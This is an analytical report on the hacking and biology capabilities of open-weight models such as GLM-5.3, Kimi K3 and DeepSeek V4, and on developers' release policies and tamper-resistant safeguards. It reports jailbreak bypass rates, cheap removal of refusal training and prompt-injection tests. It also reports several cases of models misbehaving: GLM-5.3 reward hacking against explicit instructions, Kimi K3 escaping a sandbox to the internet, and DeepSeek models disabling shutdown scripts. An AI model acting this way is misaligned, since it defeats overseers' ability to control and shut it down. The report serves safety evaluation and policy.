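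The difference probably comes from how the requests were worded. Security professionals build exploits to test their own systems, and nothing in an ExploitBench task suggests that the person asking is a criminal. GLM-5.2 had learned to refuse people who state a bad purpose, but few attackers would state one. UK AISI similarly reported that safeguards barely interfered with its tests of GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro. V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a finished program operates), but this did not hold up the testing.

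CAISI measured how often models answered sensitive biology questions and how much relevant detail they gave. GLM-5.2 answered fewer of these questions than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but many more than the US models, and its answers were more detailed. This was true with and without a public jailbreak.

SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks (those useful for both legitimate and harmful work) that it was given, according to The Next Web, which cited TechCrunch. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not complete the hacking benchmark with it. SaferAI also placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. The Next Web does not report the number of tasks or the scores, so it is hard to compare SaferAI's biology result with CAISI's. On hacking, both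 found that GLM-5.2 would do technical work that could serve an attack.

GLM-5.2 did have one strength, which was its resistance to hijacking. CAISI had the model work as an office assistant and placed malicious instructions in the emails, calendar entries and documents it handled, using the best of 31 published attacks. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2. When CAISI used an automated system to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the US models. Its resistance is a large improvement on DeepSeek's 2025 models, but it doesn't protect people whom a user of GLM-5.2 decides to attack.

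### Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American institutes, tested Kimi K3 together and published their results on 23 July 2026. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24%. CAISI's own assessment gave GLM-5.2 a slightly lower score of 21.4%, so only scores from the joint evaluation are safe to compare with K3's. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can run any program on the target. K3 achieved this in none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average. The top US models averaged 76.2% on the benchmark, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

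This gap is much wider than the one on CyberGym in DeepSeek's August comparison, where K3 came close to Anthropic's Fable 5. CyberGym only tests whether a model can reproduce a flaw, while most of the ExploitBench score depends on what the model can do with the flaw afterwards. Leading models that all score around 80 on a benchmark can still differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

K3 did better on the simulated corporate network. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Four hosted models that were already publicly available had also completed it, the best of them in six or seven attempts out of ten.

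K3 could take over a simulated network but could not fully exploit a single flaw in the browser engine V8, which is among the most heavily defended software in the world. The network's designers put weaknesses in it to be found, and taking it over mostly requires persistence and the ability to chain ordinary steps together. The institutes concluded that K3 could autonomously attack small, weakly defended company systems if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. They also noted that the simulation has no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms.

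One success in ten attempts is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If the true rate were 10%, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The single run that finished is therefore more important than the average of step 17 for someone who can run the model as often as they like.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from developing exploits or attacking the network in any of these tests. The institutes ran fewer tests than usual because of how K3 was hosted, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. They therefore gave that estimate a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models.

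### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and warned that it was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. Outside testers then examined GLM-5.3 more heavily than any earlier Chinese release and agreed that its hacking ability had risen sharply.

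On 17 September, CAISI published an assessment that found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). On 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation that found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploit code (日本時事新聞, 2026, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*). However, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed GLM-5.3 more than half a year behind the best closed models.

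Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether Z.ai's safeguards would stop an attacker. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, depending on the test. The same attacks did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells a competing product and designed the tests itself, so the comparison with Claude deserves some caution. The finding about GLM-5.3 is easier to accept because a security firm with no model to sell found no resistance.

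The firm Irregular ran the released version of GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, the model refused none of them. It completed three at least once, the strongest result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In the successful attacks, it started from one compromised application, got into internal services, coordinated actions across several machines and extracted the target data. It also wrote and repaired its own scripts. Irregular had seen closed models follow a similar path, beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

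Irregular also studied how GLM-5.3 reached its answers in one set of tests, which asked it to find vulnerabilities that the researchers had inserted into open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training, sometimes for an early clue and sometimes to confirm what it had already found. The instructions didn't forbid this, and Irregular had seen closed models do it too. But such a test partly measures memory, so it can overstate how well a model would find flaws in private or newly written software.

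In separate tests, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory. The model repeatedly did so anyway and used the code to get correct answers, so a tester who checked only the answers would have missed the violation. Irregular described this as reward hacking, which means earning a good score by breaking the rules of the task. Z.ai had tried to prevent reward hacking during training, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), but its methods did not eliminate it.

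Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed hacking material from the model's training data before releasing the weights. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that the model complied with 0.3% of requests about chemical, biological and cyber attacks when they asked directly, and with up to 99.4% when they attacked its safeguards.

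### How soon the results came

Government testers have become faster. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek appeared more than eight months after the original R1 was released, and its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking took 36 days. For GLM-5.2, CAISI (2026) finished its evaluation 22 days after the weights came out and published it nine days later.

| Model | Weights available | Government results published | Gap |
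|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 253 days after |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 days after |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 31 days after |
| Kimi K3 | due by 27 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 4 days before |
| GLM-5.3 | late August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | about 3 weeks after |

Quick test results help defenders decide which systems to patch first, but results that arrive after the weights are released come too late for the developer to fix the model. For the month after GLM-5.2's release, the public had no hacking scores for it from CAISI or Z.ai.

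The institutes needed a week to test the hosted version of Kimi K3 and publish their results. That left four days before the date Moonshot had announced for releasing the weights, which is little time to act on a worrying result, and Moonshot had not publicly promised to delay if the institutes found one. Because the model was hosted, the institutes could not run it on their own machines or modify it, and the hosting arrangement limited which tests they could do. UK AISI planned to run its full set of tests on K3 once the weights were out.

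Holding back a model's weights does not by itself produce public results. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks and spent that time evaluating the model with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. CAISI's assessment still came about three weeks after the release, and Irregular's two months after.

### What the tests left out

None of CAISI's tests show GLM-5.2 at its most dangerous. CAISI left the model-level safeguards in place for every model and did not test a version of GLM-5.2 with the refusals removed, so it described its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. CAISI also did not fine-tune GLM-5.2 to be better at hacking, which OpenAI had done with gpt-oss. UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the models either, and it thought its results slightly underestimated their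 capabilities.

The safeguards probably made little difference to the hacking scores, because GLM-5.2 and K3 did not refuse the exploit tasks. Extra training, better supporting software and larger budgets could raise the scores more than removing refusals would. CAISI stopped each ExploitBench attempt after 300 messages, but an attacker can let a model continue past that point.

The biology results are harder to interpret because CAISI scored whether a model answered and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answer was correct. A detailed but useless answer would look as dangerous as a working method. The results show that GLM-5.2's biology safeguards were weaker than those of the US models, but not whether its answers would help anyone make a weapon.

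Some evidence suggests that GLM-5.2 knows a lot of biology. It scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and 74.5% on FrontierScience, another set of expert questions. Mythos Preview scored 92.9% and 83.0% respectively. GLM-5.2's gap with the best US model was much smaller in science than in hacking. High scores for general knowledge do not establish practical skill, but they make the missing biology tests more worrying than they would be for a weak model.

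Most published results are about hacking because hacking is easier to test than biology. A computer can check whether an exploit worked, and a tester can run the same simulated attack on ten models in a few days. A good biology test needs specialist judges or laboratory volunteers. The joint assessment of K3, UK AISI's comparison, and the published tests of GLM-5.3 by CAISI, Anthropic and Japan's institute all concern hacking. Chemical weapons appear mainly in refusal tests.

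Loss of control has received even less attention. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 ignored explicit instructions, and a model that breaks rules to finish a task is harder to supervise. The OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) reports that K3 got out of a secure test environment in the UK and reached the internet, without causing direct harm. Both are reasons to test further, but neither measures how well a model could copy itself to other machines or avoid being shut down.

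## How have some developers tested a model before publishing its weights?

OpenAI and Thinking Machines each trained a copy of their own model to bring out its most dangerous abilities and measured the result before publishing the weights. Z.ai announced a two-week delay for GLM-5.3 after the model's hacking skill grew faster than the company expected, but the model card does not report what Z.ai learned during the delay. In December 2026, DeepSeek published rules for its future releases. All four companies decide for themselves whether to release the models they build.

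### What a refusal test misses

OpenAI noted in its August 2025 study of gpt-oss that developers of open-weight models had been estimating potential harm by reporting how often their models refused unsafe requests. A copy trained to stop refusing can behave very differently.

Testing only the released version of a model can greatly understate what a modified copy can do. One of OpenAI's biology tests asks for written answers to questions about creating a biological threat, and human experts score about 20% on it. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. OpenAI's researchers then trained a copy to comply and to do better at biology, and the copy scored higher than the experts.

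The researchers cut the model's refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly 0% without hurting its performance on GPQA, a graduate-level science test. They had no refusals to remove for hacking, because gpt-oss never declined OpenAI's hacking exercises. The model turned out to be a fairly weak hacker, so a refusal test on those exercises would have made it look more dangerous than it was.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

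Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the means to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the ability to train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. That limit is sensible, because a group that could train such a model would gain little from downloading gpt-oss.

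The researchers then acted as attackers, using the system OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models. They relied mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a good score. They trained gpt-oss to comply with harmful requests and, in separate runs, to improve at biology and hacking. For biology, the model practised on specialist questions with a web browser, and for hacking, it practised on 264 capture-the-flag challenges. OpenAI described the method only in outline and did not release the altered models.

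OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also tracks self-improvement, a model's ability to advance AI development. The researchers left it out of the study because they thought gpt-oss was far from the level of concern and that a little extra training was unlikely to change this. The study therefore includes no results on whether the model could escape human control.

The researchers ran the same biology tests on DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking, which attackers could already download. They also tested Perplexity's Deep Research, a commercial product apparently built on R1, to estimate what R1 could do with a web browser. For a hosted comparison they used OpenAI's o3, and in biology they used a version that does not refuse, to approximate what an attacker might get by jailbreaking a hosted model. OpenAI had already rated o3 below "High" on its own risk scale, where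 a model reaches High in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

The biology results for the fine-tuned gpt-oss were as follows.

| Test | What it measures | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Practical know-how, in multiple-choice form | One point ahead | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Behind | Slightly ahead of R1-0528 |
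| Gryphon Free Response | Written answers about creating a threat | Behind | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Working out why an experiment failed | Behind | Clearly ahead of all three |
| Four tests by SecureBio, averaged | Knowledge of pathogens and laboratory work | About level | 3 to 5 points ahead of R1-0528 with a browser |

TroubleshootingBench is the most informative of these. Scientists with PhDs wrote up procedures they had used, then introduced mistakes and described what went wrong. The procedures can't be found online, so a model cannot do well by remembering the answer. The original gpt-oss also beat the other open-weight models on this test, so the fine-tuned model's advantage did not come only from the harmful training. But even the fine-tuned model was worse than human experts at finding errors in procedures.

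SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on risks from biotechnology, helped run the last group of tests. It finished its analysis before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, so the external comparison covers only DeepSeek's model. The strongest downloadable models had changed by the time gpt-oss was released.

Fine-tuning barely improved gpt-oss's hacking. The rise in its score on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and every version scored below o3. The researchers also tested the models on five practice networks, and no model took over any of them without hints. gpt-oss usually failed for reasons that had little to do with security, such as managing its time badly, misusing its tools and giving up on promising approaches too early. Other ways of drawing out more ability added at most four percentage points.

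The researchers also estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three-quarters of the professional set. That many attempts may be practical for a well-funded attacker searching open-source code for flaws on a private machine, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability already available from downloadable models but did not significantly advance the frontier. The fine-tuned version was weaker overall than o3, which was below OpenAI's High capability threshold. These findings, along with OpenAI's wider assessment of threats and safeguards, contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

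The researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm but not the other open-weight models they compared it with, which biased the comparison. The bias made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to those models than it was, which supports OpenAI's claim that the release added little. It also means that the study understates how dangerous the other models already were.

A bigger uncertainty is whether the researchers found the most the model could do. They acknowledged that they had used simple scaffolds and a small training set with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They also measured added risk only by test scores, although a model can be more dangerous because it is cheap to run or easy to fine-tune.

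OpenAI raised an objection to its own method of comparison. A series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, can bring downloadable models to a dangerous level without any single release looking like a large step. The researchers therefore advised developers to consider absolute risk as well. For gpt-oss, OpenAI used the High threshold to do this.

Another objection to the study is that nobody outside OpenAI could have stopped the release. SecureBio ran tests, and METR was among the groups that gave feedback, but OpenAI chose the tests, defined High and made the decision. This matters most where the evidence left room for judgement, such as whether "a small amount" of new biological capability was acceptable. A company that wants to release its model is badly placed to settle that alone. However, OpenAI published its scores, comparisons and doubts in enough detail for outsiders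 to challenge the conclusion.

### Thinking Machines and Inkling

Thinking Machines released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in July 2026, and on 31 July it explained how it decides whether to publish weights. It asks whether the model is safe and whether the people and organisations who would have to cope with its misuse are ready for it.

The question about the model covers which harmful tasks it can complete, how easily people can use it, and what happens if someone removes its guardrails. On the ecosystem, Thinking Machines wants organisations to be able to fix weaknesses early or catch attacks in progress, and researchers to build AI tools that strengthen defences on a large scale. A model that is too risky to publish one year might therefore be acceptable the next if defences improve.

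Defenders need access to capable models to prepare, but widening access also reaches more people who might misuse them. Thinking Machines proposes widening access in stages, with options such as monitored hosted access, fine-tuning on the company's own servers and early access for vetted defenders. At each stage it would choose the most open option that the evidence supports. This gives a developer more choices than publishing or withholding the weights. However, the world's readiness is much harder to measure than a model's performance on a test, and a company under pressure to release could easily persuade itself that the world is prepared.

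Inkling did not put the question about readiness under much strain. Thinking Machines said that neither model was among the most capable at the frontier, so its decision turned mainly on whether the weights would add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. It tested the models in three ways:

- Its own staff measured what the models knew about weapons and hacking and whether they could use that knowledge in realistic settings. They also tested responses to harmful requests, including a set in 17 languages that paired harmful text, images and audio with innocent look-alikes.
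- Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release. FAR.AI covered hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model recognised tests. Scale AI tested general misuse, and Handshake AI examined conversations with vulnerable users.
- A fine-tuning study tried to bring out the models' worst-case abilities.

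Thinking Machines' testing of Inkling was broader than OpenAI's study, which did not test for loss of control. Thinking Machines also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make a harmful ability easier to use. OpenAI had listed such factors among those its own study did not capture.

Thinking Machines concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk, and reported that in its internal tests the models performed in line with other open-weight models. How reassuring that is depends on which models it used for comparison. OpenAI had compared gpt-oss with R1-0528 and Kimi K2. By the end of July 2026 the comparison could include GLM-5.2, which CAISI judged to be about as good at hacking as a leading hosted model from February. A model can therefore perform in line with other open-weight models and still be much more useful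 to an attacker than anything available when OpenAI ran its tests.

### Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 without publishing any hacking results. Less than two months later, on 14 August 2026, it announced GLM-5.3 and published hacking scores. Z.ai wrote in the model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's hacking ability had "developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up the later stages of training.

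| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, reproducing known flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench, building exploits | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved out of 869 in six hours | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 improved most over GLM-5.2 on the tests closest to a real attack. It gained about seven points on CyberGym, where the leading models already had similar scores. Its ExploitBench score more than doubled, and it solved more than three times as many ExploitGym tasks. It still scored far below the two American models on both exploitation tests.

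The improvement was less accidental than the model card suggests. According to Axios, Z.ai had specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise hacking tasks in controlled environments. The model's security skills improved more than the company had planned, particularly its ability to turn flaws into working exploits.

GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes all of GLM-5.3's gains to further training. This is worrying for anyone who relies on tests of a model as released. Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights in June, so a well-resourced group could in principle have tried similar training on them. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 without extra training, so it could not have shown how capable the model might become with further training.

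OpenAI's researchers had found that extra hacking practice barely helped gpt-oss. That is compatible with Z.ai's result, because GLM-5.3 also became much better at coding and long tasks, and the researchers had attributed gpt-oss's failures to weaknesses in that kind of general ability. But Z.ai's experience suggests that a small fine-tuning run can produce much less improvement than a larger one would, so a developer that copies OpenAI's method can't assume its own model will improve as little as gpt-oss did.

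Z.ai planned to use the two-week delay to test and strengthen GLM-5.3's safety controls. In the meantime, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments with tiered access. Accounts differ on whether Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, 11 days after the announcement, or on 28 August, after the full two weeks.

Z.ai presented the release as a gain for defenders. On the day of the announcement, it opened a site disclosing security flaws and said that GLM models had found more than 2,400, over 1,000 of them of high or critical severity. Some were in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software. Z.ai also offered to have a GLM model scan the code of open-source projects for bugs. Defenders with early access could use the two weeks to find and fix some weaknesses, but that is very little time to get fixes onto other people's machines.

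The delay's effect on the model's own safeguards is less clear. The model card doesn't report refusal rates or results for biological or chemical weapons, and it doesn't describe what Z.ai found or changed before publishing the weights. After the release, Anthropic's researchers got past the model's safeguards in most of their attempts, and the model refused nothing in Irregular's simulated attacks. If Z.ai strengthened the safeguards in the weights, the improvement was not enough to stop either group.

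The model card also does not explain why the company considered the hacking scores acceptable in a model that anyone could download.

### Outside tests of DeepSeek's models

Two Chinese groups published tests of DeepSeek's models in the weeks before the company announced its new policy. Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of V4.1 Flash in October 2026. DeepSeek did not give the group funding, free computing or special access, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). After a warning that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. This fell to 2% when Fangcun explicitly told the model to allow the shutdown.

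DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which covers hacking, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Concordia designed, ran and interpreted the tests, and DeepSeek agreed not to review, revise or veto the findings. They fixed the payment in advance, so it did not depend on the results.

Concordia found that V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of both the best open-weight and the best closed models in all five areas. The model could help people find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests and might lower the knowledge needed for certain tasks with both legitimate and harmful uses. It had limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over long periods. Concordia's tests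 included areas that DeepSeek had left out when it published V4 Pro's hacking score in August.

When Concordia used jailbreaks that adapted to the model's responses, the model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk. Adding external guardrails, which are not included in the download, restored 18 to 47 points. In the shutdown tests, the model rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without these guardrails and in 12% with them.

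Both groups warned that the models often seemed to recognise that they were being tested, and Concordia noted that this happened frequently in its shutdown tests. The shutdown figures are therefore weak evidence of how either model would behave in ordinary use. A model might behave better because it suspects a test, or treat an artificial situation as a puzzle to solve. The jailbreak results are easier to interpret because an attacker cares only whether the model gives a useful answer.

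Concordia tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro through an API, a connection for sending requests to a hosted model, and examined only the responses. It did not retrain the weights as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss, so its results do not show how dangerous V4 Pro could become if retrained. Concordia published the results on 25 November, 104 days after DeepSeek released the official version, which was too late to affect the release.

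In November Tencent worked with the safety firms Fangcun and Alice to test its Hy4 model before releasing it, according to Stan (2026) in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*.

### DeepSeek's rules for future releases

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its risk policy on its website's Transparency Center. It covers the risks of cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation such as large-scale deception, and loss of control. DeepSeek said it remained committed to open weights, but it now assesses open release and hosted service separately, and approval for one does not carry over to the other.

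DeepSeek places each candidate model in a tier for each kind of risk by comparing it with other companies' models. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* and 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, describe the tiers as follows:

- **L1:** The model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek may publish the weights once the model passes the applicable safety assessment.
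- **L2:** The model matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but remains below the frontier of hosted models. DeepSeek must analyse how close it comes to the company's red lines, put mitigations in place, complete a guardrail-free test, consider a staged release and get explicit approval from its ethics committee. It gives priority to mitigations that still work after release.
- **L3:** The model matches or beats the frontier. DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless its analysis shows a safety margin below the red lines, with an internal written record.

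The tiers apply to each risk separately because a model with an ordinary average score across benchmarks can still be outstanding at something dangerous.

DeepSeek also distinguishes between what a model can do and what it tends to do. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains that the company regards a model that can deceive people but shows no inclination to do so as a different case from one with both the ability and the inclination. This distinction is useful for a hosted model, whose behaviour the developer can monitor and correct, but less reassuring for a downloadable one, because fine-tuning can change a model's inclinations much more easily than its abilities.

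Every model that DeepSeek plans to release openly must undergo the guardrail-free test in all four areas, whatever its tier. According to press descriptions, the test removes only the filters around the model and does not train out its refusals. OpenAI's worst-case test also trained out refusals, then tried to increase the model's dangerous skills. A model could therefore look safe in DeepSeek's test but become much more harmful after someone else trained it further for a few days.

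The tier can also depend heavily on which tests DeepSeek chooses. In DeepSeek's August comparison, V4 Pro matched Anthropic's Fable 5 on CyberGym, and that score alone would point to L3 for hacking. Concordia later found the model below the best open-weight systems in every area, which would point to L1. The results probably differ because the tests measured different things at different times, and GLM-5.3 was available for comparison only in the later one. Under the new rules, an L3 rating would bar the release unless DeepSeek could show a safety margin, while an L1 rating would allow it without a committee vote.

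DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and sets no numerical limits when it tests a model before publishing its weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). There are reasonable grounds for this, since tests go out of date quickly and a fixed score can soon lose its meaning. But it gives the experts a lot of freedom, especially in deciding what counts as a sufficient margin.

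DeepSeek's ethics committee must have at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from its management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The company may invite outside experts when needed, and it separates the staff who evaluate models from those who manage releases. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports that DeepSeek will not go ahead with a release if the remaining risk is unacceptable, and that it can postpone the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous capability.

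The most useful change for outsiders is a promise that each model card will confirm that DeepSeek evaluated the model under the policy, name the risks covered, summarise the results, including any external ones, and give the reasons for release, according to 程. The V4 cards had none of this. DeepSeek has not promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for L3 models, according to ChinaTechNews, so outsiders may see the least of its reasoning about these models, which matter most.

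### Who could stop a release?

| Case | Who decides | What the developer publishes | What would stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | OpenAI, after testing with SecureBio | Scores after harmful fine-tuning, comparisons with other models, and the method in outline | No fixed rule, though a High rating or a large lead over other open-weight models would have counted against release |
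| Inkling, July 2026 | Thinking Machines, after tests by four outside organisations | An account of the tests and the company's conclusion | Evidence of material added risk, which would favour a more restricted form of access |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Z.ai, after giving selected partners early access | Scores on three hacking tests | No stated condition, only a delay of fixed length |
| DeepSeek's future models | DeepSeek, with committee approval for L2 and L3 | A model-card statement with a summary of results and reasons | An L3 rating without a documented safety margin, or remaining risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable |

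DeepSeek has the clearest rule for refusing to publish a model, while OpenAI ran the more demanding test. A developer that combined the two would fine-tune its model to be harmful, test it against a limit set beforehand, and withhold the weights if the model exceeded that limit. Z.ai's approach is the furthest from this. It announced how long it would delay the release before it had finished testing, which suggests it had already decided to release the weights and was deciding only when.

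None of the four developers gave an outsider the power to block a release. 刘 doubts that companies will enforce their own safety commitments when these conflict with commercial interests, and that doubt is fair for all four. DeepSeek's arrangement with Concordia partly addresses this, because a company that cannot edit or suppress an evaluation has to defend its decision against published evidence. In this case, the evidence came out more than three months after the weights. The new policy allows for external results in the model card, but in the published accounts DeepSeek does not commit to getting them before release.

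## Can safeguards survive changes to the weights, and has anyone used such methods?

No published safeguard reliably survives a determined effort to retrain a downloaded model. Data filtering, which keeps dangerous material out of the training data, comes closest. Small models trained on filtered data withstood far more hostile retraining than models with safeguards added later. Among the developers of leading open-weight models, Moonshot has published the clearest account of using data filtering. Removing hacking data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro lowered its score on an exploit test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above the previous model's 33%.

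### Why refusal training comes off so easily

A language model learns most of what it knows during pretraining, the long first stage of training. Developers then train it to refuse some requests, using much less data. This later training teaches the model when to withhold an answer but leaves the underlying knowledge mostly in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier work by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities. A little more fine-tuning on a related task brings the hidden ability back.

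Removing a model's refusals takes little money or data. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat for under $200 in computing, and Yang and colleagues subverted models' safety training with about 100 examples. Zhan and colleagues removed the protections from a hosted model through its developer's fine-tuning service. A host can at least detect such an attempt and withdraw the altered model.

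Researchers have also tried unlearning, which means training a finished model to lose specific knowledge, but it has proved almost as fragile. A March 2026 survey by Casper and colleagues found that the leading refusal and unlearning methods consistently failed within dozens of steps of hostile fine-tuning. A step is one small update to the weights, based on one batch of examples. An attacker who can run a few dozen steps can usually run thousands.

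### Training against simulated attacks

One response is to train the model against simulated attacks before release. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced such a method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker who has the weights and can retrain them for several hundred steps, but who cannot spend a large fraction of the original training cost.

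TAR starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard, which does not have to be durable. The researchers then repeatedly fine-tune the model for 64 steps as an attacker would, measure how much harmful skill this restores, and adjust the weights from before the attack so that a similar attack would restore less. Each adjustment also penalises any loss of useful skill. In the experiments on dangerous knowledge, they repeated this process 750 times.

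In symbols, the training searches for weights θ that minimise

λ₁ · E[H(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · R(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attack, H measures the harmful skill that remains, and E averages over different attacks. R measures the loss of useful skill, and it rises when the model predicts ordinary text badly or when its internal processing of that text drifts from how it worked before the loop began. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between H and R. The researchers set λ₁ to 4 for biology and hacking and 3 for chemistry, with λ₂ at 1.

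The choice of H mattered a great deal. When the researchers trained the model to make the attacker's own training go badly, it learned to make the attacker's errors rise sharply in the first few steps, but the attack then quickly recovered. They got better results by training the attacked model to stay uncertain about the next word of dangerous text, and this protection lasted for the whole simulated attack.

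It is also difficult to work out how changing the original weights would affect the result of a 64-step attack. Tracing the effect back through every step may not be feasible. As a shortcut, the researchers calculated the correction for the attacked model and applied it directly to the original.

The researchers tested TAR on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. They measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on expert topics that are close to weapons work but not themselves hazardous. They then ran up to 26 different fine-tuning attacks, most 500 steps long. The table gives the percentage of questions the model answered correctly. Random guessing would score 25%.

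| Domain | No safeguard | TAR before attack | TAR after attack (average) | Best rival method after attack | General knowledge, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 61.3 | 67.3 and 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 44.3 | 68.2 and 56.5 |
| Hacking | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 41.3 | 68.2 and 60.7 |

After the attacks, models protected with TAR still scored fairly close to guessing, while the rival methods lost most of their effect. But TAR also lowered the model's general-knowledge score by an average of 10.6 percentage points. In the biology experiment, the loss was about 30% of the model's advantage over random guessing. Few companies that sell models on their benchmark scores would accept such a drop.

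TAR was much better at suppressing knowledge than at protecting refusals. After tampering, attackers got harmful answers 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for ordinary refusal training. The model's score on a ten-point conversation test fell from 8.1 to 6.3. Even TAR's suppression of knowledge held up unevenly against some kinds of fine-tuning that differed from the simulated attacks.

### What happened when other researchers attacked it

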